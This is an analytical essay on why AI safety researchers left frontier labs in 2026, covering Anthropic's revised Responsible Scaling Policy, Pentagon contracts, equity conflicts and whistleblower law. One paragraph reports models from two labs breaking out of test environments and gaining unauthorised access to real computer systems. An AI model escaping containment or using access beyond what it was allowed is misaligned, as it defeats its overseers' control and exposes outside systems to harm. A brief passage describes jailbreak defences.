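On 9 February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, published his resignation letter. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) grouped his resignation with those of Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI that Wednesday, and two of xAI's founders, who quit within 24 hours of each other. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) described researchers responsible for building guardrails as walking away from their jobs. Tech Brew (2026) connected the exits with the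 speed of product launches. In a year OpenAI had shipped more than 20 model updates, as well as shopping, an app marketplace and advertising.

The people who left gave different reasons. Hitzig objected to advertising in ChatGPT, which she thought could lead OpenAI to manipulate its users. Altman had called advertising a last resort in 2024, so she was reacting to a reversal, though not one about catastrophic risk. Sharma wrote that the world was in peril from several crises at once and that people find it hard to let their values govern what they do. He did not name a policy, and he hoped to study poetry. The xAI founders left days after SpaceX bought their company.

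OpenAI also closed its Mission Alignment team that week. The team, set up in September 2024 to help staff and the public understand the company's mission, had only six or seven members. OpenAI moved them to other teams, gave their leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist, and called the change a routine reorganisation. It had already closed the Superalignment team and, in October 2024, another team that advised on whether the company was ready for human-level AI. Nobody seems to have resigned publicly over the end of Mission Alignment. OpenAI had never promised that team a share of its resources, so its members had less reason than Leike to feel cheated.

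### What Anthropic changed in its Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its RSP on 24 February, fifteen days after Sharma's letter. Some staff had presumably seen drafts by the time he left, but he did not mention the policy in his letter. Williams and Freund compare the new text with the old in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Both write for GovAI, an AI governance research group, but they give their own views.

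| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards not ready | Pause training and release, with an exception for competition | No promise to pause |
| Protecting model weights from hostile states | Anthropic's own requirement for more dangerous models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Safeguards for future models | Set out for two levels beyond current abilities | Set out for the next level only |
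| AI that automates AI research | A written case that risks are acceptable, once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | A higher threshold, and no promise of such a case |
| Reports | Mainly on individual models | Overall risk reports every three to six months, and a public list of non-binding safety goals |

The old pledge had exceptions, though few people talked about them. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version widened this to cover less careful competitors, which is the exception Mowshowitz quotes. Under that version, Anthropic would start with strict safeguards and could relax them if others did not follow. Under version 3.0, it starts with weaker safeguards and will adopt stricter ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

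Anthropic did not remove any existing safeguards. It still promises to keep its current protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do. It also promises to make a serious effort to match a competitor's better safeguards when it can at a similar cost.

### The argument over whether Anthropic broke a promise

Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, led the rewrite. He and the company mainly argued that the risk depends on every frontier lab, so a lab that stopped alone would let less careful ones take the lead and would lose its ability to do useful safety research. They also thought the old policy discouraged honesty. If Anthropic declared that a model had reached a dangerous level, it would have to add expensive safeguards or pause, so its staff had a reason not to declare it. Karnofsky added that nobody can yet achieve the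 highest level of security against hostile states, and that adequate regulation looked unlikely.

Critics were angrier about what Anthropic's staff had said than about these arguments. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the online forum where much of the dispute took place, wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company even if it later wanted to back out. When he complained that Anthropic was advancing AI capabilities despite what he took to be an earlier promise not to, they had replied that any earlier promise was vague, whereas the RSP was an explicit commitment he should hold them to.

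Most of those conversations were private, but Habryka could also point to a public one. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, had told another critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". In 2026 Hubinger answered that he had been rebutting a complaint about unclear wording, not ruling out a change to the policy. This is a fair reading of the text, since the RSP always allowed revision. But when a candidate asks whether a lab would pause, an employee who replies that the clause is clear gives the impression that the lab will follow it.

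Habryka had also predicted the change. For years he had told Anthropic's staff that they could not protect model weights from state-backed hackers and that the company would rewrite the requirement before having to meet it. He says most of them dismissed this, and some told him to defer to the company's head of security. A candidate who knew something about computer security could have doubted that part of the pledge long before February 2026.

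Another participant wrote that people had made career decisions based on the pause commitment. Karnofsky replied that this was probably partly true, but that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what or who had changed their plans because of it. His request for names is reasonable and bears directly on whether pledges sort researchers. But it is hard to satisfy, because the people most likely to have joined Anthropic for the pledge still worked there and owned shares in it.

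Williams and Freund at first had a fairly negative view of the new policy, but their opinion of it improved. They still believe it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that Anthropic would have caused a scandal by breaking an explicit pledge, but will not cause one by acknowledging high risk in a report and justifying its decision to go ahead. But they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They valued the new reports, while noting that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They also worried that other labs would copy the weaker commitments without the reports.

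Potential recruits had a different complaint. A research fellow on Astra, a programme for people starting careers in AI safety, wrote that many of the fellows were now "much more nervous about working for Anthropic". The fellow later explained, speaking personally, that almost none of them had expected the company to pause except in extreme circumstances, and that they were nervous because they trusted its leaders' judgement less. The fellow thought better strategists would have made the change months earlier.

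On this account, Anthropic damaged its reputation by dropping a pledge that its likely recruits had hardly believed in. This is possible because people can treat a broken promise as evidence about everything else a company says. However, the account rests on one person's description of a group, and people who are nervous about an employer may still take a job there.

### Whether staff left over the new policy

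No researcher appears to have resigned publicly over version 3.0 in the weeks after it came out, and recruitment did not obviously fall. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic was the most common destination for people leaving DeepMind in the year to August 2026, and about half of that year came after the change. The yearly figure could hide a fall in the second half, and it excludes researchers who decided not to apply.

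One reason for the lack of resignations may be that Anthropic pays so well. In the model of two labs, a researcher's belief in the pledge affects the choice of employer only when the safer lab pays less. An employee who valued the pause commitment at $300,000 a year, and whose best alternative paid $500,000 less, would stay after the pledge was dropped even though it had mattered to them. The lack of resignations therefore shows that few people valued the pledge at more than the pay and shares they would lose by leaving, which was a large sum with a stock-market listing on the way.

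Staff who wanted a firmer pledge also had nowhere to go, since the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided theirs too. Others must have agreed with Karnofsky or never expected a pause. If pay was holding people back, some should leave once they can sell their shares, whereas those who agreed with the change have no reason to.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

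Anthropic's staff also had a dispute with the Pentagon to think about that week. On the day the new RSP came out, the Pentagon gave Anthropic until Friday 27 February to permit all lawful uses of its models. Anthropic refused on Thursday, keeping its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. On Friday, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon contract, which it said protected the same limits, though some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court in March.

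Within three days, the company dropped one pledge and kept another, though keeping it did the company some harm. Employees who disliked the first decision had a reason to be proud of the second. The Astra fellow noticed that people at Anthropic were discussing the RSP but were thinking mostly about the Pentagon. Even with perfect records of who left in March, researchers could not separate the effects of the two decisions.

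The departures that people have linked to the dispute were from labs that accepted the Pentagon's terms. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics hardware, resigned in early March. She said that surveillance without a judge's oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation than they got.

At Google, around 250 people in DeepMind and the research division signed a petition asking Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, to stop any deal that crossed the same lines. Dean signed a court brief in support of Anthropic. Google still reached an agreement with the Pentagon around the end of April. Alexander Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who had organised the petition, then resigned. He said the contract placed no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and that he could not stay in good conscience.

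One critic of the labs says that other DeepMind staff left too and that some began a drive to form a union. Dean, the chief scientist, later left to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate scientific experiments. Mowshowitz has speculated that the contract contributed to Dean's decision, but wanting to start the company could also explain it. If Turner and a few colleagues were the only ones to leave over the contract, then perhaps 1% or 2% of the 250 people who signed the petition resigned.

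### The resignations of September 2026

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 in a post that drew more than 115 million views. Within a week, Joe Benton, from Anthropic's safety team, and Josh Engels, from DeepMind's, published their own reasons for leaving. Both had already left in August, so Coxon's announcement did not prompt their departures. Benton said that the post made him want to explain himself sooner than planned.

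Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he must have joined around May, more than two months after the company dropped its pause pledge in February. He still thought it more cautious than OpenAI. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) mentions the dropped pledge, which readers could easily mistake for his motive.

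He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, though he feared that competition would eventually make it do so. He did not think any company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, which suggests that no lab could have kept him by writing a better policy.

Coxon's decision to leave cost him money, which makes his sincerity easier to believe. Anthropic's staff must stay for six months before any of their shares vest, and he left two months short of that, with a stock-market listing expected within weeks. Someone who wanted both the money and the attention would have waited. He did not give up everything, since he kept shares in OpenAI, a rival of the company he was criticising. But he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling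 with our lives'*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes".

Two senior researchers who stayed at Anthropic agreed with much of what Coxon said. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. Both are about as worried as Coxon, so the level of worry can't explain why he left and they stayed. They disagree with him about whether a worried person does more good inside a lab.

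Benton's argument in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) is also about the whole industry. He thinks competition makes every frontier lab spend too little on safety, and he would like AI to keep improving at today's pace instead of the faster one the labs want. He doubts governments will act while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening inside them, and he joined the nonprofit evaluator METR to help change that. He never mentions the RSP, but he asks for a minimum standard for safety frameworks and independent assessors to check that companies meet it, which suggests he no longer thought a lab's own policy was enough.

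Engels gave similar reasons. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that he enjoyed working at DeepMind but thought the chance of AI causing enormous harm within five years was frighteningly high. He wrote that every AI company is trying to build superintelligence. He turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI and went to METR to study why alignment fails and whether existing safeguards are adequate. His DeepMind colleague Bilal Chughtai also left. *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Chughtai feared AI was advancing faster than alignment research.

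These departures followed a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, as PBS reported. Both companies paused some evaluations. OpenAI also halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August, then on 28 August began training one that it described as significantly more powerful than anything it had released. Benton and Engels both cited the incidents. The timing also suggests that the incidents mattered more than the new RSP, since they came a few weeks before the departures and the RSP came about six months before.

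### Do broken pledges cause exits?

Some researchers leave because of how a lab treats their own field. When Carlini, a computer security researcher, moved from DeepMind to Anthropic in 2025, he wrote that DeepMind's leaders could do more to support research on security and privacy. He kept the details of his complaints private and planned to stay at Anthropic for only a year at first. His is one of only eight cases on this list, which leaves out people who didn't publicly explain their reasons.

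| Researcher | Left | Changed policy or broken promise given as a reason | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Yes, too little computing power | Anthropic |
| Carlini | Google DeepMind, 2025 | In part, weak support for his field | Anthropic |
| Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | No | Planned to study poetry |
| Hitzig | OpenAI, February 2026 | Yes, advertising | – |
| Turner | Google DeepMind, after April 2026 | Yes, the military contract | – |
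| Benton | Anthropic, August 2026 | No | METR |
| Engels | Google DeepMind, August 2026 | No | METR |
| Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | No | Left the industry |

On this evidence, researchers do leave over broken promises, but the breaches that drove them out had immediate effects. Leike could not run his experiments without chips. Hitzig and Turner objected to a product and a contract that already existed. By contrast, Anthropic's pause commitment concerned a decision the company had not yet faced, and nobody's work changed on the day Anthropic dropped it. If that difference explains the pattern, a lab can weaken a promise about the future and lose few staff, provided it does so before the promise comes due. Labs would then lose the fewest staff over the kind of change that matters most for catastrophic risk.

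Eight people are too few to establish this. Journalists write about people with a dramatic message, so a researcher who was quietly disappointed by the new RSP and moved to a university would be missing from any such list. Public statements also don't show how much each reason mattered. Someone may blame the race between labs when a changed policy first made them doubt their employer.

### Do leavers choose the lab with the stronger pledge?

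Leike, Carlini and Schulman all moved to Anthropic while it still had its pause commitment, and Coxon chose Anthropic over OpenAI after Anthropic had dropped the commitment. Anthropic was growing fast and hiring for safety work throughout, so a safety researcher who wanted a job at a frontier lab would often have ended up there anyway. Coxon's choice suggests Anthropic's reputation outlasted the pledge. He could have been relying on other parts of its record, such as its refusal of the Pentagon's terms a few months earlier.

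The pattern cannot hold for people who leave Anthropic. It has the best reputation for safety, so researchers who are disappointed with it have no better lab to join. They either leave the frontier labs altogether or go back to one they trust less. Sharma, Benton and Coxon all left the labs. As safety-minded researchers gather at Anthropic, a larger share of their resignations will be from Anthropic, and a larger share of those who resign will leave the labs altogether, even if nobody's preferences have changed.

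Engels's case is therefore the most informative of the eight. He came from DeepMind and had offers from two other frontier labs, so his choice shows what he preferred when a job at Anthropic was available. One researcher's choice is only an anecdote, but METR could ask all its recruits which offers they declined.

### Are more of them leaving for independent bodies?

People were leaving labs for independent organisations long before 2026. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in January 2021, around the same time as Anthropic's founders, and set up a nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center. Its evaluation team, led by another former OpenAI researcher, Beth Barnes, later became METR. In *Reflections on AISI*, a former DeepMind researcher describes leaving in December 2023 to join the UK's AI Security Institute. Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, saying he wanted to be more independent,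 and later founded an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies. Kokotajlo started a forecasting group.

Two safety researchers from different labs joined METR within weeks of each other, which is noticeable for an organisation of its size but does not show that a growing share of leavers choose independent work. Nobody has published how many people left the labs' safety teams each year, so a rise from one or two moves to three or four could simply reflect larger teams.

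Independent bodies have become more attractive places to work. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development and promised outside evaluators the same access to Anthropic's models as its own staff have. A month later Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work on those terms and would publish its results. This access removes a large disadvantage of working outside a lab, since outsiders have seldom been able to study the most capable models before release. Benton and Engels had decided before the promise was public, so it can't explain their choice.

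Researchers still give up a lot when they leave a lab. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in a company they evaluate. A researcher who moves from Anthropic to METR, which evaluates AI models, may therefore have to sell their Anthropic shares or avoid evaluating the company they know best.

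## How safety-minded staff influence the lab they work for

Few researchers who worry about AI risk have resigned over it. Those who stay can make their lab safer only by changing its decisions, either by arguing or by threatening to leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called these two responses voice and exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about what customers, members and citizens do when an organisation gets worse.

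### When a threat to leave strengthens a complaint

When ten researchers leave a lab, its managers know that something is wrong, but not whether the researchers left over pay or a dropped pledge. Staff who stay and complain can explain their reasons, though speaking up takes effort and managers can ignore them. Hirschman thought people who can easily leave are less likely to speak up. However, managers also take a complaint more seriously when the person making it might otherwise leave.

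Suppose a lab's safety staff want it to delay a model by a month. The delay would cost the lab $300 million, and replacing each researcher who resigned would cost $10 million. Delaying is cheaper than refusing if a refusal would cause more than 30 resignations. A safety team of 20 can't threaten that many resignations alone, but it can if 15 capabilities researchers would leave too.

For a threat to resign to work, the lab must also believe it. Managers may doubt someone who would forfeit $5 million in shares, especially if no other lab has a better safety record. Safety-minded staff at Anthropic are in roughly that position. Hirschman saw an advantage in it, because people with nowhere else to go have a strong reason to put their effort into complaining.

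Hirschman used a declining state school to show what can go wrong when leaving is easy. The parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools. The school then has few people left who can explain what has gone wrong, and may have no financial reason to improve. Hirschman suggested that such a school might do better without competitors, because those parents would have to stay and complain. By the same reasoning, Anthropic may have weakened criticism inside OpenAI by giving the critics there somewhere else to work.

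Exit can also encourage voice. Hirschman acknowledged in 1993 that the growing number of people leaving East Germany in 1989 had led those who wanted to stay to protest. Similarly, on a small scale, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, two senior safety researchers who stayed said publicly that they shared many of his fears.

Hirschman wrote mainly about customers. Employees are in a weaker position than customers because managers control their work and promotion. A manager may treat a complaint as disloyalty, so even a loyal employee may keep quiet. Later researchers added another response, neglect, in which unhappy employees stay but make less effort.

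### Who is left after the first resignations

In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007), the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described a related process, arguing that when a group suffers a shock, its doubters leave first. Those who remain are more extreme on average, even if nobody has changed their mind, and they then hear arguments from only one side. He compared this to cooling a trapped gas by letting the fastest atoms escape, since each takes more than its share of the energy. He supported the argument with anecdotes, such as a mailing list that moved left after its libertarians withdrew.

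In Hirschman's example, the parents who leave a school care about it more than average, while in Yudkowsky's, the members who leave a group believe in its cause less than average. In both cases the people who stay are more alike. For a lab, it matters whether the people who leave are those who care most about safety or those who care least.

Suppose a lab has 100 researchers whose concern about safety is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and only the 30 above 7 would object to a risky launch. If the lab breaks a pledge and everyone above 8 resigns, average concern falls only from 5 to 4, but the number who would object falls from 30 to 10. If the lab instead holds back a product and everyone below 2 leaves in frustration, the average rises to 6 and all 30 objectors remain. Departures can therefore reinforce a lab's existing carelessness or caution.

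When an outspoken researcher resigns, several colleagues could also become quieter. Yudkowsky thought that a persistent, articulate critic makes milder disagreement look normal, and that once the critic has gone, the next most critical person becomes the oddball. He developed the idea while moderating internet discussions and warned readers to take it with a grain of salt, and it may not hold inside a lab.

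### Refusing work, arguing and going public

Refusal works best when a lab depends on a small group with rare skills. In 2018, Bloomberg reported that nine engineers in Google's cloud division had refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that would have helped the company bid for sensitive military contracts. Google postponed the feature but now sells an air-gapped cloud service, so the engineers only delayed the work. They objected to military use, not to catastrophic risk from AI.

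Arguments inside a lab seldom become public, and many of the known cases come from lawsuits, which tend to expose arguments that went badly. Several emerged from Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, which a jury decided in OpenAI's favor in 2026. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports an OpenAI employee's testimony that Musk called him a "jackass" when he challenged Musk over AI safety. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* describes testimony from Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, that Sam Altman had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need a review by the deployment safety board. Her concern shows that even a formal review depends on who decides when it applies.

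An open letter lets staff show how many of them agree. About 4,000 Google employees, roughly 5% of the workforce, signed a letter in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Around a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons, a promise it dropped in 2025. The 250 Google staff who signed the 2026 petition on military AI won no similar concessions. They were fewer, and military contracts had become more common among Google's competitors.

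In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI labs, eleven of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked labs to stop enforcing agreements that prevented criticism over risk, and to set up anonymous ways to reach directors, regulators and independent experts. They were too few to threaten a lab with mass resignations, and had more effect as witnesses. California later required large developers to set up anonymous internal reporting.

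Whistleblowers can bring in an authority the lab has to answer. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to waive whistleblower rewards. OpenAI replied that its policies protected such disclosures and that it had already changed its exit terms.

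### Getting other teams to follow a safety policy

Safety researchers seldom control the products, servers and customer contracts that a safeguard depends on. Karnofsky, who worked full-time at Anthropic from January 2025, mainly on the RSP, thinks the policy helped solve this problem. His best example is Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. The RSP required strong defences against people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. That requirement was the main reason researchers developed classifiers, separate models that screen what users ask and what Claude answers.

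Deploying the classifiers involved much of the company. Engineers had to build them into live products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided who should be exempt, and made sure partner companies offering Claude used the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a common goal, and a Responsible Scaling Officer followed the relevant decisions across departments.

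Anthropic also published a report on these safeguards. Staff could still loosen a safeguard later, but when someone proposed doing so, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change publicly in its next update.

Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved such strong defenses without something like the RSP, though he is unsure they were worth all the effort. He thinks the results for information security were mixed. Staff concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave the company's network, and disagreed about what the standard required. He concludes that targets should be ambitious but achievable, partly because the requirement to keep out state-backed hackers was unattainable. That is sensible management, but it also favors targets that won't seriously slow the company down. Karnofsky helped run the policy he was describing,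 and no outsider has published a comparison with what Anthropic would have done without it.

His experience changed how he thinks safety policies spread. He once expected labs to compete over the text, but now he expects committed employees at some labs to do useful things in the spirit of a policy, and other labs to copy the results that outsiders can see. He thinks RSPs work mostly through people who take them seriously. If he is right, the same document could accomplish a lot at Anthropic and almost nothing at a lab without such people, so a pledge's effect depends partly on where researchers choose to work.

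Staff can use the same influence to loosen a policy. In February 2025, Karnofsky began pushing for what became version 3.0, and he succeeded a year later. He and his critics both wanted to reduce risk, so employees who sincerely care about safety may take either side of such an argument.

### Whom OpenAI's staff supported in November 2023

The most powerful threat staff have made at a frontier lab was in defence of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. On Friday 17 November 2023 the board dismissed him, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had threatened to quit and join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt over Sam Altman’s ousting* (2023).

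The threat was easy to believe. SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis* quotes the letter's statement that Microsoft had assured the signatories there were jobs for all of them, so they would not have had to look for work or leave their colleagues behind. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* notes that Altman was back five days after his dismissal.

Staff had several reasons to sign. Many were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. The board had given them little explanation to weigh against their loyalty to him. Once most colleagues had signed, anyone who refused also risked being left at an almost empty company.

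Ilya Sutskever's case shows that a signature could reveal little about the signer's opinion. He had voted to dismiss Altman, but he also signed the letter calling on the board to resign (Fortune, 2023). Testifying in the Musk trial, he confirmed writing a memo to the board in 2023 that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" (Fortune, 2026). He said he had signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He co-led the Superalignment team, so even a strongly safety-minded person could conclude that supporting Altman's return was the lesser evil.

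It is also unclear whether Altman's dismissal was about safety. Helen Toner, a director who voted for it, testified that there was no single cause and described a pattern involving his honesty and resistance to oversight. Anonymous sources in 2023 pointed to a disagreement over how fast to sell AI and how to limit the harm. The signatories accused the board of endangering the nonprofit's mission, so some may have believed they were protecting that mission.

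Even so, the crisis weakened one of OpenAI's safeguards, its nonprofit board's power to remove a chief executive who put business ahead of the mission. The staff showed that the board could not use this power against their wishes. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could face the same problem if it wanted the company's board to replace a leader whom employees supported. Staff influence makes a lab safer only when enough employees put safety ahead of whatever else they would lose.

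### Shares and the cost of objecting

Employees who hold equity can lose a lot of money if a safety delay lowers their lab's value. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that Joshua Achiam, the former head of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, confirmed in court that his stake was worth more than $10 million. If a delay cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, someone with that stake would lose at least $1 million. People who assess risk would ideally have no such financial interest, even if it doesn't decide their judgement.

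The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, explained why he was joining Anthropic in late 2025 to help design Claude's character. He expected to accept shares despite the conflict of interest. A commenter asked why someone whose work might show that a model was unsafe should stand to lose huge sums by saying so.

Another Anthropic employee replied that shares had barely affected their own decisions and that friends and colleagues were a far greater source of bias. A third commenter pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them, and the employee accepted that outsiders had reason to be sceptical.

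That employee had pledged half their shares to charity. Like the founders' pledges, this leaves a conflict of interest, and Anthropic's donation matching can make it larger. Early staff could have the company add three dollars to each dollar they pledged, on up to half their shares. Someone with $10 million in shares who pledged $5 million would direct $20 million to charity. If the share price halved and the company's match fell with it, the employee would lose $2.5 million and the charities $10 million. An altruistic employee might find the charities' loss harder to accept.

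Paying safety staff only in cash would remove the direct conflict of interest. But Carlsmith warned that if this lowered their total pay, skilled researchers who care about both money and safety might choose capabilities work instead. He also cited his family, his freedom to change careers and his ability to fund his own projects as reasons to keep his shares, which he said he might give up if his role changed. One commenter suggested that holding shares can make a safety advocate more persuasive inside a company, because colleagues can see that the advocate would lose money too.

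### What staff may say in public

Staff who leave a lab lose a way to influence it if they cannot say why they left. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he expected this to cost about 85% of his family's net worth. After Vox reported the terms, Sam Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company then released most former staff from the promise.

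The threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out, because people signed without knowing whether it would. Former employees' silence before mid-2024 is therefore weak evidence that they were content with the lab.

Anthropic had secret agreements of this kind too. Carlsmith considers that bad, but notes that the company has stopped using them and no longer enforces the old ones. He also thinks that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, made a misleading public comment about the practice on the company's behalf. McCandlish later clarified the comment.

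Current employees face different limits. Carlsmith negotiated his before he started. He needs Anthropic's approval to publish anything specifically about his work there, such as the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He can publish other writing, including on AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also keeps the communications staff informally updated. These terms are fairly generous, but he was already a well-known writer with bargaining power, and a junior researcher may not think to ask for them.

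Carlsmith expected that informal pressures would remain. Readers search an employee's remarks for clues to the company's position, which can discourage someone from raising a subject at all. Access to confidential information makes it harder to know what is safe to mention, and a busy job leaves less time to write. Carlsmith said that if he couldn't write as much as he wanted, he would see that as a strong reason to leave.

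Carlsmith also worried that outsiders would read too much into his choice of employer. He trusted Anthropic more than some of its competitors, but he saw a double-digit percentage chance that AI would destroy humanity's future. He thought no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He published these opinions before he started, which made it harder to treat his arrival as an endorsement.

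### How colleagues change one another's views

A researcher can become less critical while still following every rule. Carlsmith thought that an AI company might be something of an echo chamber and that people absorb the beliefs around them. Experiments support this concern, since people often leave group discussions more confident and more extreme in their views even when they have learned little.

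When staff come to share their colleagues' opinions, it is hard to tell whether they are conforming or learning. Someone who joins a lab sees evidence that outsiders lack, such as how carefully colleagues test a model, and may reasonably become more optimistic. Carlsmith therefore refused to promise that his opinions would never move towards those of other staff. His precautions were to write down his main beliefs beforehand, keep talking to people who disagree, and live cheaply enough that he could afford to leave. Other people can compare the beliefs he wrote down in 2025 with what he writes later.

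Labs could study the problem by surveying recruits about AI risk before they start and again after two years. If safety staff became more optimistic than equally well-informed outside evaluators, that would suggest that social pressure rather than evidence had changed their views. However, people who grow more worried may resign before the second survey, so researchers would have to survey those who leave too.

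### Legal protection for whistleblowers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects frontier-lab employees who report concerns if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the lab has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns, send them monthly updates and brief directors every quarter.

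Other laws fill some of the gaps:

| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Staff responsible for critical safety risks | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues able to investigate |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | All employees | Suspected breaches of any law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues able to investigate |
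| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act | Most workers, including those at Google DeepMind in London | Breaches of law, or danger to anyone's health or safety | Employer or regulator, and the press in limited circumstances |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, for the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors and applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | Employer or authorities, and the public in limited circumstances |

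A capabilities researcher in San Francisco who notices a danger that breaks no law has the weakest protection, because California's SB 53 may not cover that person's job. The act also doesn't protect anyone who goes to a journalist. It does help staff enforce a written policy, because a lab breaks the law if it ignores the framework it published under the act. Employees whose jobs are covered can report that violation to the attorney general even if nobody is in immediate danger.

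In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that would cover a wider range of workers and prevent employers from making them waive their rights. Congress had not passed it when SB 53 took effect.

Even a protected employee may struggle to prove retaliation. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, after he had sent directors a memo calling the company's security inadequate. He says managers told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI says it dismissed him for leaking information and that his security concerns played no part. Under SB 53, if an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

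## Whether safety researchers do more good together or spread out

Safety researchers can press for caution only at the lab that employs them, but any lab can use the work they publish. If most of them join Anthropic, they may work better together while leaving other labs with fewer people to notice a problem. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how much of their work reaches the other labs.

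### How concentrated they are

Estimates of the number of safety staff vary widely. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists 67 active organisations with about 604 full-time technical safety staff, including 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. McAleese used team web pages, LinkedIn and published research, and called the results intuitive guesses. Some readers thought his figures for the labs were too low, and one said DeepMind's team had more than 40 people.

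In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) counted about 373 people working on AI safety among the more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of her Bloomberg column. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and DeepMind together. More than half of the four labs' safety staff would then be at OpenAI, although McAleese thought OpenAI had half as many as DeepMind. The two counts presumably cover different jobs. For example, OpenAI's 200 may include people who deal with everyday misuse of ChatGPT.

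Anthropic seems to employ the most safety researchers relative to its size. According to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), safety teams make up under 5% of all staff at Anthropic, under 3% at DeepMind and OpenAI, under 2% at Meta and under 1% at xAI.

Papers are easier to count than people, so the last column of the table measures how concentrated safety work is using the Future of Life Institute's list of technical safety papers relevant to extreme risks. Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of firms' market shares. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the number of equal-sized firms that would be just as concentrated. For example, three labs with 10 researchers each score 3, while labs with 24, 3 and 3 researchers score 1.5.

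| Year | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | Alibaba | Equivalent number of equal labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |
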